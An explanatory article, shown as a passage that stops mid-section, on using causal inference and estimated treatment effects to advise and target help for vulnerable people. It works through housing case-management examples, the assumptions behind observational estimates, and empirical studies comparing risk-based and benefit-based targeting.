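# Using causal inference to advise vulnerable people, and the risks of acting on estimated treatment effects

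## Advising one person from data about others

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Researchers in medicine, economics and social policy have long used it to judge whether a drug or programme works. Agencies, clinics and AI systems now also use it to estimate, from records about other people, which form of help would benefit a particular person. The people they advise are often homeless, out of work, poor or in a mental health crisis, and usually cannot tell whether the advice is good.

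At a hypothetical housing service, a client in severe difficulty asks an adviser whether to accept case management, in which one worker coordinates her benefits, health appointments and dealings with landlords. The adviser has records of 1,000 earlier clients, including how serious each client's difficulties were, whether the client had a case manager, and whether the client was in stable housing a year later.

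| Difficulty | Clients | Had case management | Stable housing after a year, with it | Stable housing after a year, without it |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Severe | 500 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Mild | 500 | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The client is asking about herself, and every number in the table describes somebody else.

### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

Let Y be 1 if a client is in stable housing after a year and 0 if not. Before the client decides, she has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the outcome with case management, and Y(0), the outcome without it. Her *individual treatment effect* is the difference between them:

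ITE = Y(1) − Y(0)

If she would keep a home with a case manager and lose it without one, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If she would lose it with a case manager and keep it without one, the effect is −1. If her housing would be the same either way, the effect is 0. The effect depends on what "without a case manager" means. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, point out that "the causal effect of aspirin" is meaningless until someone specifies the dose, the duration and the alternative. For the housing client, the alternative might be a waiting list or a different charity, and the effect could differ between the two.

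Nobody can observe this effect, because a person either gets the treatment or does not, and the other outcome never happens. The statistician Paul Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Collecting more records does not help, because none of them can contain the missing outcome.

Holland allowed one way around the problem, which is to assume that things stay the same. We can learn what a light switch does by flipping it and looking, provided that the room would otherwise have stayed dark and that having been dark first doesn't affect how the lamp responds. A person who tries a year without help and then a year with it meets neither condition. Rents will have changed in the meantime, and a year of insecure housing may have left her with debts or an illness she didn't have at the start.

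Dawid and Senn (2023) stress in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the individual effect is just as hidden after the outcome as before it. If the client accepts case management and is still housed a year later, she knows Y(1), her outcome with case management, but she might have stayed housed without it.

A treatment's effect on one client may not be a single fixed number. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) separate several reasons why an effect can vary even for the same person: the timing of the treatment, chance, and error in measuring the outcome. They find that, for the same person in the same randomized trial, the effect can be positive under one definition and negative under another. So even a perfectly informed adviser would have to say which year and which kind of effect the answer is about.

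### What an average can and cannot stand in for

Holland's other way out, and the one that nearly all applied work takes, is to give up on the single person and ask about a population. The *average treatment effect* is

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E means the average over everyone in the population. The second form is the useful one. Some people can supply the average outcome with treatment and different people the average outcome without it, so no one has to live through both. In the housing service, 65% of all clients would be in stable housing if everyone had a case manager and 60% if nobody did, an average effect of 5 percentage points. (This takes the table's percentages as true effects within each group, which in real records is an assumption that someone has to defend.)

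A treatment can have an average effect of zero and still help some people and harm others. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with an imaginary family of 20 people who might each receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if everyone received the transplant, and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them, save six others, and make no difference to the remaining eight.

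One can get closer to the individual by averaging only over people who resemble her. The *conditional average treatment effect* is

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where X stands for the recorded characteristics and x for the values that this client has. It is 10 points for clients in severe difficulty and zero for those in mild difficulty. Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2025), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, give a real case where the distinction mattered. Numerous observational studies and two small experiments had failed to detect any average effect of hospitalizing suicidal emergency patients on their later suicidal behaviour. A subsequent observational study found one subset of patients whom hospitalization helped and another whom it harmed.

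A CATE is an average over people who share the same recorded traits, and the effect on any one of them can differ from it, though some of the machine learning literature more or less calls it "the effect for you". Vegetabile (2021) objects to this in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, using a small artificial model. Each person's effect is 1 + x + z, where x is a recorded trait and z an unrecorded one. Both traits average zero, and the standard deviation of z is three times that of x. If their correlation is −1/3, they offset each other so that the CATE is exactly 1 for every value of x. An analyst with perfect data on x would conclude that the treatment helps everyone equally, but the individual effects vary so widely that about 36% of them are negative.

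Vegetabile also shows that "people like you" is not a single group. In another constructed example, a randomized trial, the effect grows as one trait moves away from its average and shrinks as a second trait moves away from its own. Two advisers who each sorted people by a different one of these traits would correctly report opposite patterns from the same trial. The housing client could likewise be compared with earlier clients in severe difficulty, clients of her age, or clients with a similar history, and each group would include different people.

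### Does the hidden part matter for the decision?

Researchers disagree about how much an adviser should care that an average effect can hide opposite effects on different people. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. A health ministry might regard the two as equivalent, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug would not.

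They argue that data on what people choose for themselves can sometimes distinguish such cases. In their main example, also invented, 49% of men survive if assigned the drug and 21% if denied it. When men choose freely, 70% survive. Anyone who survives under free choice but would have died without the drug must have taken it and been saved by it, so the drug saves at least 70 − 21 = 49% of men. It cannot save more, because only 49% survive when assigned it. The drug raises survival by only 28 points, so it must also kill 21%. For women the trial results are practically identical, but their choices and outcomes imply that the drug saves 28% and kills none. Dawid and Senn calculate that the trial alone would show only that the drug saves between 28% and 49% of patients and kills between 0% and 21%.

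Dawid and Senn nonetheless call the approach "dangerously misguided". Their rule is to treat whenever the CATE is above zero. This produces the most recoveries of any rule that uses the same information about patients, so departing from it leads to more deaths. They also doubt that the conditions for Mueller and Pearl's calculation will often hold, and that people have a pair of predetermined outcomes at all. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) adds that Mueller and Pearl used the evidence about free choice only in their own method, and that the ordinary approach, given the same evidence, always gives the same answer on whether a treatment is harmful.

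Dawid and Senn seem to be right about how to choose an action, at least if the aim is for as many people as possible to do well, but that does not settle what the adviser may say. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, sort causal questions by the information they require. A randomized trial is enough to estimate averages. The share of people whom a treatment harms depends on how the two potential outcomes are related within each person, which a trial alone does not establish, and a claim about one named individual requires even stronger assumptions. They warn against using a population average to support an individual claim. The adviser can therefore tell the client that, among people with difficulties like hers, about ten more in every hundred end up in stable housing with a case manager. This does not show that case management will help her,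 or that it has never caused anyone to lose a home.

### Risk, average benefit and benefit for people like her

A worried client might ask "Will I lose my home?", "Does case management work?" or "Would it work for someone like me?" These are different questions, but they sound alike, and advisers and software designers treat them as one.

Her *baseline risk*, Pr(Y(0) = 0 | X = x), is the probability that she will lose her home if she gets no help. For clients in severe difficulty it is 60%. It would be just as high if case management were useless, because it doesn't compare actions. The ATE measures whether case management works on average, which a funder needs to know before paying for the whole programme. Of these three quantities, only the CATE measures whether it works for people like her.

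The confusion between risk and benefit has practical consequences in housing. Many American cities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to rank homeless people for scarce housing support. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that predicting who will return to homelessness is a different task from estimating what more or less intensive housing help would do for them. In the invented service, the clients at higher risk also happen to gain more. Nothing guarantees that elsewhere: a person can be in great danger and beyond the reach of the help on offer, or in moderate danger and easily helped. (Whether scarce help ought to go to those most at risk or to those who would gain most is partly a moral question.)

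### What makes a person vulnerable here

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on emotionally responsive chatbots, treats vulnerability as a relation between a person, a situation and a form of exposure. It draws on the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who speaks of "layers, not labels". The paper gives good reasons not to define the vulnerable as a list of groups, such as the homeless or the mentally ill. Such lists never end, and they are slow to include a person who was secure in January and has lost a job by March. They also attach a stigmatizing label to people who may need no protection. The paper still uses group membership as one clue among several, because some risks, especially to children, do not show up in what a person says.

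Parts of European law take a similar view. Recital 58 of the EU's AI Act describes people who apply for public benefits, including housing assistance, as typically dependent on them and "in a vulnerable position in relation to the responsible authorities". Under Article 7, the European Commission can add new uses of AI to the Act's high-risk list. It must weigh factors that include how severe the harm could be, whether people can reasonably opt out, and the imbalance of power between the two sides, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. According to a 2024 commentary from Oxford University Press, this wording is also relational, in that the imbalance can come from the person's age or lack of knowledge, but also from the other side's authority or from economic circumstances.

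A person receiving advice based on estimated effects is vulnerable to the extent that wrong advice would seriously harm her, she has few other places to turn, and she has little power to refuse. The housing client is vulnerable in all three ways. A mistake could mean a year on the street. There may be no other service in town, and if the same agency controls her rent payments, she may feel she has little choice but to accept.

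She also cannot check the advice. Few people can audit a statistical model, and a second opinion may be hard to get. A patient with money can see another doctor, but the housing service may be the only body that holds the records, and a second adviser who consults the same model will repeat its errors. Even with expertise and independent help, she would never see the outcome of the option she did not take, so she cannot learn from experience whether the advice was right. A client who keeps her home despite following bad advice may well recommend the adviser to her friends.

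Xu and colleagues also describe *pathogenic* vulnerability, which is vulnerability that a protective measure creates or worsens. The term comes from the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds. Case management would be an example if it made a tenancy conditional on attending every appointment and a client lost the flat for missing one. This is one way an individual effect could be −1.

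### Three ways the advice arrives

An estimate can reach the person *through a professional*, such as a caseworker or a doctor, who sees it and then talks to the client. The VI-SPDAT works roughly like this. A caseworker interviews the client for about an hour and asks about stigmatized and sensitive matters. The professional may know something not in the records and can disagree with the estimate. The client has less room to disagree. In the institutional systems that Liu and colleagues study, officials can act, while the people they decide about can only respond, appeal or contest.

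In an *automatic allocation* there may be no conversation. The software ranks people or applies a cut-off, and the person learns whether she has a place. The European Commission gives as examples a system that ranks eligible people for a limited number of home-care hours, and one that assesses and prioritizes applications for unemployment or income support. It classes both as high-risk. This is a decision about the person rather than advice to her, but it rests on the same kind of estimate, and she may not know about the estimate.

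Advice can also come directly from software. Liu and colleagues leave this route out of their framework because their intended users are institutions, not individual consumers, but it is no longer marginal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300, or some 5,000 conversations. Some users handed value-laden personal decisions over to the chatbot and appeared to carry out its scripts word for word. If the housing client asks a chatbot her question, the answer may draw on no records of comparable clients, and no caseworker is there to notice that.

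## Choosing what to predict: risk, need or benefit

The housing client wants to know whether help is likely to do her good. The service advising her must also decide whom to help, because it has too few case managers for all its clients. If it had a place for everyone, it could offer one to each client with a CATE above zero, without comparing clients. With a fixed number of places, it must rank clients, and someone has to choose what the ranking model will predict before anyone builds it.

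### Two rules for 100 places

Liu and colleagues contrast two rules for handing out scarce help. With r(x) for baseline risk, they are:

Risk rule: help if r(x) = Pr(Y(0) = 0 | X = x) > t

Effect rule: help if CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] > c

The service sets the cut-offs t and c so that the number of people it helps matches the number of places. Only the effect rule uses Y(1), the outcome with help, so a service can follow the risk rule without knowing whether its help works.

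Suppose the service has 100 places, and people in extreme difficulty now apply alongside the severe and mild groups. Each group has at least 100 applicants.

| Difficulty | Stable housing without help | Baseline risk | Gain from help | Extra people housed if this group gets all 100 places |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Extreme | 20% | 80% | 2 points | 2 |
| Severe | 40% | 60% | 10 points | 10 |
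| Mild | 80% | 20% | 0 points | 0 |

Under the risk rule, all the places go to people in extreme difficulty, and 22 of them end up housed instead of 20. Under the effect rule, the places go to the severe group, and 50 end up housed instead of 40. If the three groups were equally large, allocating places by lottery would lead to four more people being housed on average, twice the gain from helping those at highest risk.

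That comparison counts every success equally, and many people would not. A *welfare weight*, w(x), is how much one extra success counts when it goes to a person of type x. An agency that uses such weights ranks people by w(x) × CATE(x). Suppose a success in the severe group counts 1 and a success in the extreme group counts w. The risk rule is then worth 2w and the effect rule 10, so the risk rule is better only if w is above 5. If case management did nothing for people in extreme difficulty, no weight would make the risk rule better.

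Risk does carry some information about benefit. For a yes-or-no outcome,

CATE(x) = Pr(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) − Pr(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) ≤ 1 − Pr(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) = r(x)

so the average gain can never exceed the baseline risk. No treatment of any kind could raise the mild group's chances by more than 20 points. A low risk therefore rules out a large benefit, while a high risk leaves room for one without showing that this particular treatment will supply it.

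Financial help can prevent homelessness only for people who would become homeless without it. In six jurisdictions of the San Francisco Bay Area, applicants for this help complete an online risk screener. Klingmann and Gross (2026), in *Serving Highest Needs*, examined about 55,000 applications and found that 61% received priority because the applicant scored above a threshold or had been homeless in the previous two years. They also cite evidence from other programmes that many applicants who appear to be at high risk avoid homelessness without support. For those people Y(0), the outcome without support, is already 1, so the money cannot improve it.

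### What a risk score measures

An agency that believes it is ranking people by baseline risk may not be, most often because it trained its model on everyone's outcomes, including those of people who got help. Such a model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under the mix of help and no help in the records. Liu and colleagues find this more common in practice than a model of Y(0), the outcome without help.

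In the original housing records, 80% of severe clients had a case manager, so 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48% of them were in stable housing after a year. A model trained on those records would estimate their risk at 52%, but their risk without a case manager is 60%. The error does no harm here, because severe clients still rank above mild ones. But if case management raised their chances from 40% to 90% and every severe client received it, their recorded risk would be 10%, lower than the mild group's 20%. A service that followed this ranking would take help away from the people who most depended on it.

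Another mistake is to predict whatever the institution happens to record. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, because billing records contain costs and staff assume that costs reflect need. Sick people who cannot get to a doctor have very low medical costs, so this method can overlook them.

*Need* differs from both risk and benefit, and usually means how badly off someone is now. Agencies often measure it with a questionnaire whose answers add up to a score, such as the VI-SPDAT, the housing questionnaire described earlier. The consultancy OrgCode developed the VI-SPDAT in 2013, and many cities adopted it to satisfy a federal requirement that they standardize their assessments and give priority to the most vulnerable. It was attractive because the alternatives were to choose people by order of arrival, by luck, or at the discretion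 of individual caseworkers. But evaluations found that the scores may miss the full vulnerability of some people, and more recent evaluations found worse outcomes for certain groups. OrgCode then announced that cities should phase the tool out.

A better questionnaire would have fixed only part of this. A caseworker who knows exactly how vulnerable a client is must still choose between a permanent flat with support, a few months' rent and a case manager. A single vulnerability score is the same whichever option she is considering.

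Schools have the same difficulty. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are at risk of leaving school early, but Liu and colleagues report that an observational study suggested the system had weak or no effects on their success. A prediction that a pupil is likely to drop out does not show a teacher whether the pupil needs tutoring, a bus pass or treatment for depression, or whether the school can provide any of these.

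However, *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. At Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. The trial tested the predictions and the advising together, so it cannot show how much the predictions contributed. Warnings may improve outcomes when they lead to effective help, and Wisconsin's schools may have had less help to offer.

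### Do the people at highest risk gain the most?

Researchers can't settle by mathematics alone whether to predict risk, need or benefit, so they have had to test it empirically. Two large experiments found, for rather different reasons in each, that the people who seemed to need help most were not the ones who gained most from it.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied reminders to renew applications for federal student aid in an experiment with more than 53,000 community college students in New York in 2017 and 2018. Staff randomly assigned students to receive either the usual emails or additional emails and texts that prompted them to make a plan or warned them what they stood to lose. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in the first year and from 38% to 50% in the second.

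In this experiment, the best policy for a limited budget reminded students with middling chances of applying on their own first, and those with the lowest chances last. Targeting the students most likely to apply also did well, but targeting those least likely to apply did very poorly. For one year of the experiment, Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding only half the students under their preferred policy would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

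A simple model accounts for much of this. Suppose a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by 1.5. A student with a 10% chance of applying rises to about 14%, one with a 50% chance to 60%, and one with a 90% chance to about 93%. The increase is largest for students near the middle. Enrollment may also be part of the explanation, because students who were not enrolled when the campaign began responded less, and a text message is unlikely to bring back somebody who has already left college.

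This evidence comes from a very light treatment, a reminder. A reminder can get a student to finish a form she already meant to fill in, but it is unlikely to solve the problems that keep the least likely students from applying. Case management is meant to address such problems, so the pattern might not carry over to it.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger treatment, cash transfers, in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*. They used an experiment in rural Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly gave poor households in randomly chosen villages about $1,000 each, roughly three-quarters of a typical household's annual spending. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households, surveyed 9 to 31 months after the transfers were due to start in their village.

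According to the 2022 working-paper version, Haushofer and colleagues used 16 characteristics of the kind that poverty programmes already record, such as household size, livestock and whether the respondent was a widow. From these they predicted how much each household would consume per person without a transfer. They also predicted how much a transfer would add to its total consumption, using a causal forest, a machine learning method designed to estimate such effects. They divided the households into five parts and made the predictions for each part from the other four, so that no household's own outcome influenced its classification, and repeated the procedure 150 times. They then compared the half they predicted to be most deprived with the half they predicted to gain most.

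Only 26% of households in the most deprived half were also in the most affected half, compared with the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. Without a transfer, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the most affected half. But a transfer raised annual household consumption by $405 in the most affected half, 64% more than the $247 increase in the most deprived half (in dollars adjusted for local prices).

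The published article concludes that targeting the money on deprivation alone is unattractive by standard criteria unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". The choice looks closer from the averages alone. If the planner had to fund all of one half or all of the other, the two would break even if a dollar for the most deprived half counted only about 1.6 times as much as a dollar for the other half (405/247). However, a planner may also pick households from both halves, favouring those that are poor and likely to gain.

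In the researchers' central case, a dollar counts about 10% more for each $100 less that a household consumes per person per year. The best half of households to treat then includes 54% of the most deprived and 68% of the most affected. For it to include 91% of the most deprived, the value of a dollar has to more than double with each $100 drop, in a population whose average consumption is only about $730. Most people would find that weighting extreme, though it is not incoherent.

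The result also depends on how gains are measured. Every household received the same sum, but households in the most affected half had about six members on average, against three in the most deprived half. The most affected half gained more consumption per household but less per person, roughly $67 compared with $83 in the most deprived half. On an index of food security, which covers things like skipped meals, the most deprived gained at least as much as the most affected.

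The size of the gap is also uncertain. When the researchers let an algorithm choose the household characteristics, the difference in consumption gains shrank from $158 to $89, with a 95% confidence interval from −$65 to $241. There may be no conflict in other settings. Haushofer and colleagues mention a study by Premand and Schnitzer that found no such trade-off in a cash programme in Niger. An agency therefore cannot assume either that need and benefit go together or that they conflict.

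### When the data cannot say who gains

The effect rule needs estimates of treatment effects, which are much harder to get than estimates of risk. Sharma and Wilder (2025) tested how much this matters in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, using data from five randomized trials. The treatments were capital grants for very poor families in India, job training in the United States, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches and small classes in Tennessee. For each trial, they compared what would have happened if an agency had given the treatment to those at highest risk, to those with the largest estimated effects, or at random.

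In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were so imprecise that very little of this evidence was statistically significant. In the job-training trial, estimated gains did not vary with risk. Risk targeting tended to do better than random allocation, but the researchers could not rule out in any trial that the two were equally good.

When Sharma and Wilder estimated effects from the characteristics recorded in the trials, effect targeting clearly beat risk targeting only in the class-size trial. In the trials of the Indian grants and the sore-throat treatment, risk targeting did at least as well, even when every person's gain counted equally. These randomized trials provided better evidence on effects than most agencies will ever have, but they still included too few people, or too little information about each person, to predict who would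 benefit.

The researchers then simulated good predictions by ranking people on their actual outcomes, which no agency could know in advance. Effect targeting now did better than risk targeting in all five trials. It usually still did better when the researchers introduced *confounding*, the distortion that arises when something affects both who gets help and how they fare. They deleted up to 40% of the records in a biased way, removing treated people who seemed to have gained most and untreated people who seemed to have least to gain. In most cases where effect targeting had an advantage, a person at the 75th percentile of risk had to count at least 4.5 times as much as one at the 25th before risk targeting was preferable. The result for the Indian grants was less robust. With 30% of the records deleted, a ratio of about 2.7 was enough, and with 40% deleted, risk targeting did as well as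 effect targeting without giving extra weight to people at higher risk.

Sharma and Wilder conclude that agencies should worry more about having rich enough data than about bias, and that large administrative datasets may be more useful for targeting than people have thought. The first claim seems right, but the second needs more care. Ranking people by their actual outcomes reflects luck as well as benefit, since someone who happened to do well after treatment looks like someone the treatment helped. The simulated advantage is therefore better read as an upper limit. They also tried only one pattern of bias. In a housing service, the bias might distort the differences between clients that matter most for targeting, with caseworkers steering help towards clients whose difficulties the records do not capture.

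Agencies with little data can compromise by estimating how benefit varies with risk alone. In the student-aid experiment, the raw estimates of individual effects were noisy, and a simpler model did considerably better. Athey and colleagues first predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, which is comparatively easy, and then used the trial to estimate how the effect of a reminder varied with that chance. This method uses risk without assuming that the people at highest risk should come first. It would miss any differences in benefit among people with the same risk, and it still requires some people to have received the treatment and others not.

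### The case for serving the worst off first

Many defenders of risk targeting see it as the right thing to do, and they have several good reasons, even though it has so far looked like a second-best method for people who lack data.

People may warrant different welfare weights, because a year in stable housing may be worth more to someone who would otherwise sleep outside than to someone who would otherwise stay with a cousin. Recording both outcomes as Y = 1 hides this difference. A weight of 5 is high, but not absurd if some people would otherwise die early. The outcome may also be too narrow. Case management that rarely gets people in extreme difficulty into stable housing might still keep them fed, safe and in touch with a doctor, and a 2-point effect on housing doesn't measure those benefits.

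Others hold that urgent need gives a person a claim to help, regardless of how much good the help will do. On this view, it is a mistake even to ask the worst off to show that they would make good use of a place. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their analysis does not address this view, because it judges policies only by their outcomes. Liu and colleagues ask only that agencies state their aims openly and debate them, since existing procedures often favor the neediest, or those who would benefit most, without anyone having discussed that preference.

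The reasons some people gain less also matter. In Kenya, widows made up 36% of the most deprived half but only 12% of the most affected half. If widows gain less from cash because they have fewer working adults at home or are shut out of markets, a rule that gives money to those who gain most from it will pass them over because of disadvantages they already have. Haushofer and colleagues warn of this, and suggest that marginalized households might need larger or longer support before they can benefit fully. They also point out that a government runs more than one programme. It could give cash to those who gain most from it while working to remove the barriers that hold the poorest back.

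However, a place that changes nothing is of little benefit to the person who gets it. In the invented service, choosing the risk rule means that eight fewer people have a stable home at the end of the year. Those eight were in severe difficulty too, and some may be as badly off as anyone who got a place. An agency may decide to accept that result, but it should do so knowingly.

It should also consider other treatments before it gives up on the people in extreme difficulty. The gain of 2 points is the effect of case management alone, and something else might help the same group more. Suppose the money for 100 case-management places could instead pay for 20 flats with on-site support, and that such a flat raised the chance of success for someone in extreme difficulty from 20% to 80%. Twenty flats would then produce 12 extra successes, more than the 10 from giving case management to the severe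 group, and all 12 would be among the worst off. A model that predicts only the effect of case management would never reveal that option.

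## Judging whether the records can answer the question

An analyst at a real housing service would not know that case management raises a severe client's chances of stable housing by 10 points, and would have to estimate this effect from *observational data*, meaning records in which people or institutions chose who got the treatment. Some records cannot support an estimate whatever the method of analysis, so it is worth checking the records before fitting a model.

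### The trial one would have wanted

A good way to check is to describe the randomized trial that would answer the question, and then ask whether the records can imitate it. A *randomized trial* assigns treatment by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in treatment. Hernán and Robins call the imagined study a *target trial*. For the housing service it might look like this:

| Part of the trial | What the service would want | What the records must contain |
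| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Who | Adults at risk of losing a home | Housing status and level of difficulty at the first interview |
| Options | A case manager within two weeks, or the usual waiting list | Which clients got a place, and what the others got instead |
| Assignment | A lottery | Whatever led staff to choose one client over another |
| Start | The day of the decision | That date for every client, helped or not |
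| Outcome | Stable housing after a year | The same measure for both groups |
| Follow-up | Every client, for the full year | The fate of clients who stopped coming |

The records lack random assignment, so the analyst has to argue that they contain enough information to make up for its absence. The analyst also has to choose the start date carefully, because a client who never got a case manager has no date on which the help began.

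In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea for software that recommends treatments to individual patients. They look for a single decision made at a definite moment, with a small number of options and an outcome that clinicians care about. They also prefer decisions without clear guidelines, because when guidelines exist, similar patients nearly all get the same treatment and the records contain few patients who were treated differently. Their example is people in hospital with acute heart failure whose kidneys begin to fail. Doctors must decide how much diuretic to give, balancing the removal of excess fluid against the need to maintain blood flow to the organs, and no guideline settles the choice.

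If the conditions do not hold, Gutman and colleagues advise the analyst to redefine the question or give it up. They recommend discussing this before anyone collects data. An agency might also discuss it before signing a contract for the software.

### Why the raw comparison is wrong

These are the 1,000 clients of the housing service, counted by whether they had a case manager:

| Difficulty | With case management | Of these, in stable housing after a year | Without case management | Of these, in stable housing after a year |
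| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 80 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 280 (56%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

In both groups, clients with a case manager did no worse than clients without one. But someone who read only the bottom row would conclude that case management makes people 16 points more likely to lose their homes.

The trouble is that staff gave most of the places to people who were already likely to lose their homes. Without help, only 48% of the 500 clients who got a case manager would have been in stable housing (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80%). Help raised this to 56%. The clients with no case manager were mostly in mild difficulty, and 72% of them did well on their own. The raw comparison mixes the benefit of the help with the difference between the two sets of people:

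56 − 72 = (56 − 48) + (48 − 72) = 8 − 24 = −16

The −24 points are the confounding, enough to bury a real gain of 8.

Comparing clients within each group removes it. The difference is +10 points among severe clients and 0 among mild ones, and since each group makes up half of the clients, the average effect is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. (The gain of 8 is larger because it is an average over the clients who got help, most of whom were in severe difficulty.)

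The analyst can make this correction only because the service recorded how serious each client's difficulties were. Without that column, the analyst would have had an estimate of −16 and no sign that it was wrong. Ten times as many records would have made that estimate more precise without correcting it.

### Four assumptions

To treat the difference within a group as an effect, the analyst needs four assumptions. Let T be 1 if a client had a case manager and 0 if not. *Consistency* is the assumption that

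Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0)

The recorded outcome of a client who had a case manager is taken to be the Y(1) in the question, and the recorded outcome of a client who had none is taken to be the Y(0). This assumption fails when one label covers different treatments. A case manager in one office may have 15 clients and visit them weekly, while a colleague elsewhere has 80 and phones them once a month. The 10 points would then be an average over two services, and the client being advised may be about to get the worse one. The assumption also fails if staff record a client as having a case manager when they make the referral, but the client never meets one. The data can reveal many of these problems if someone recorded caseloads and visits.

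Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, warn against mishandling such details. For example, an analyst who finds a drug's dose in the records may adjust for it as if it were a trait of the patient, and so hide the drug's effect. The dose belongs instead in the definition of the treatment.

*Interference* is one person's treatment changing another person's outcome. The analyst assumes that there is none:

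Yᵢ(t₁, …, tₙ) = Yᵢ(tᵢ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the treatments of all n clients, and the outcome of client i depends only on her own treatment. Housing services are likely to break this assumption. If a town has 50 cheap flats a year and case managers are good at getting their clients to the front of the queue, each client they house pushes someone else back. The records could show a gain of 10 points while the number of people with homes stayed the same. In hospitals the spillover can be a benefit, as Tjandra and colleagues note, because treating one patient's infection may protect others. Interference is rarely visible in records from a single service, but comparing towns that helped different shares of their clients can give some evidence of it.

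*Unconfoundedness* is the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ T | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Suppose two clients in severe difficulty have identical records, and the caseworker gives the only case management place to the one who turned up to every interview. If caseworkers do this often, case management will look more effective than it is. If they favour clients who seem desperate in ways nobody records, it will look less effective than it is.

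The analyst cannot use the records to test this assumption, because they don't show how the clients who had case managers would have fared without one. Gutman and colleagues note that the bias can remain even with an unlimited number of records. But the analyst can ask the people who made the decisions what they knew at the time and what they took into account. Gutman and colleagues think this is feasible because people weigh only a limited number of factors, though some may be unconscious. If a factor is missing from the records, another measurement can sometimes substitute for it, as certain blood tests do for congestion in heart failure. The analyst can also calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result.

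*Overlap* is the condition that every kind of person in the data had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it:

0 < Pr(T = 1 | X = x) < 1

The probability in the middle is the *propensity score*. It is 80% for severe clients and 20% for mild ones, so both groups meet the condition. A service that gives a case manager to everyone leaving prison would not meet it, because it would have no records of how these clients do without one.

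Analysts can largely test overlap with the data. They fit a model that predicts who got the treatment, then compare its scores for the treated and untreated. Near-perfect separation is a warning that the two groups contain few comparable people, even though such accuracy is usually desirable in machine learning. Tjandra and colleagues add that poor predictions do not prove good overlap, since the model may be bad.

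Gutman and colleagues propose that the software give no recommendation for people with extreme scores. They argue that such patients seldom need one, because clinicians already treat them all alike. This is less reassuring in social services, because if staff never offer a place to anyone with a criminal record, software that gives no recommendation for those people leaves the practice unchanged. Gutman and colleagues do suggest checking whether vulnerable groups have unusually extreme scores, which would at least reveal such a practice.

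If all four assumptions hold, the unseen outcomes drop out of the problem:

E[Y(1) | X = x] = E[Y(1) | T = 1, X = x] = E[Y | T = 1, X = x]

Unconfoundedness justifies the first step and consistency the second, while overlap ensures that there is somebody to average over. The same steps work for Y(0), so

CATE(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

which is the difference within each group in the table.

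Recording more about each client tends to make unconfoundedness more plausible, because fewer factors stay hidden, but it also tends to reduce overlap, because it becomes easier to predict exactly who got help. When two clients match in every recorded respect and only one got a place, either luck or something unrecorded made the difference. The estimate is reliable only if that difference came from luck or from something that doesn't affect housing.

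Tjandra and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat effects estimated in this way as hypotheses and test them in randomized trials where possible. Gutman and colleagues are more willing to act. They accept that many individual estimates will be wrong, but think a system is worth having if its recommendations would improve average outcomes over current practice. However, estimating that improvement from the same records requires the same assumptions, so hidden confounding can bias that estimate too.

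### Mistakes about what came first

Analysts with long lists of variables are tempted to adjust for all of them, including some that the treatment itself has changed. Suppose case management helps severe clients only by keeping them out of rent arrears:

| In arrears at six months? | Share of clients with a case manager | Share of clients without one | Stable housing after a year, with or without one |
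| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| No | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Yes | 40% | 60% | 20% |

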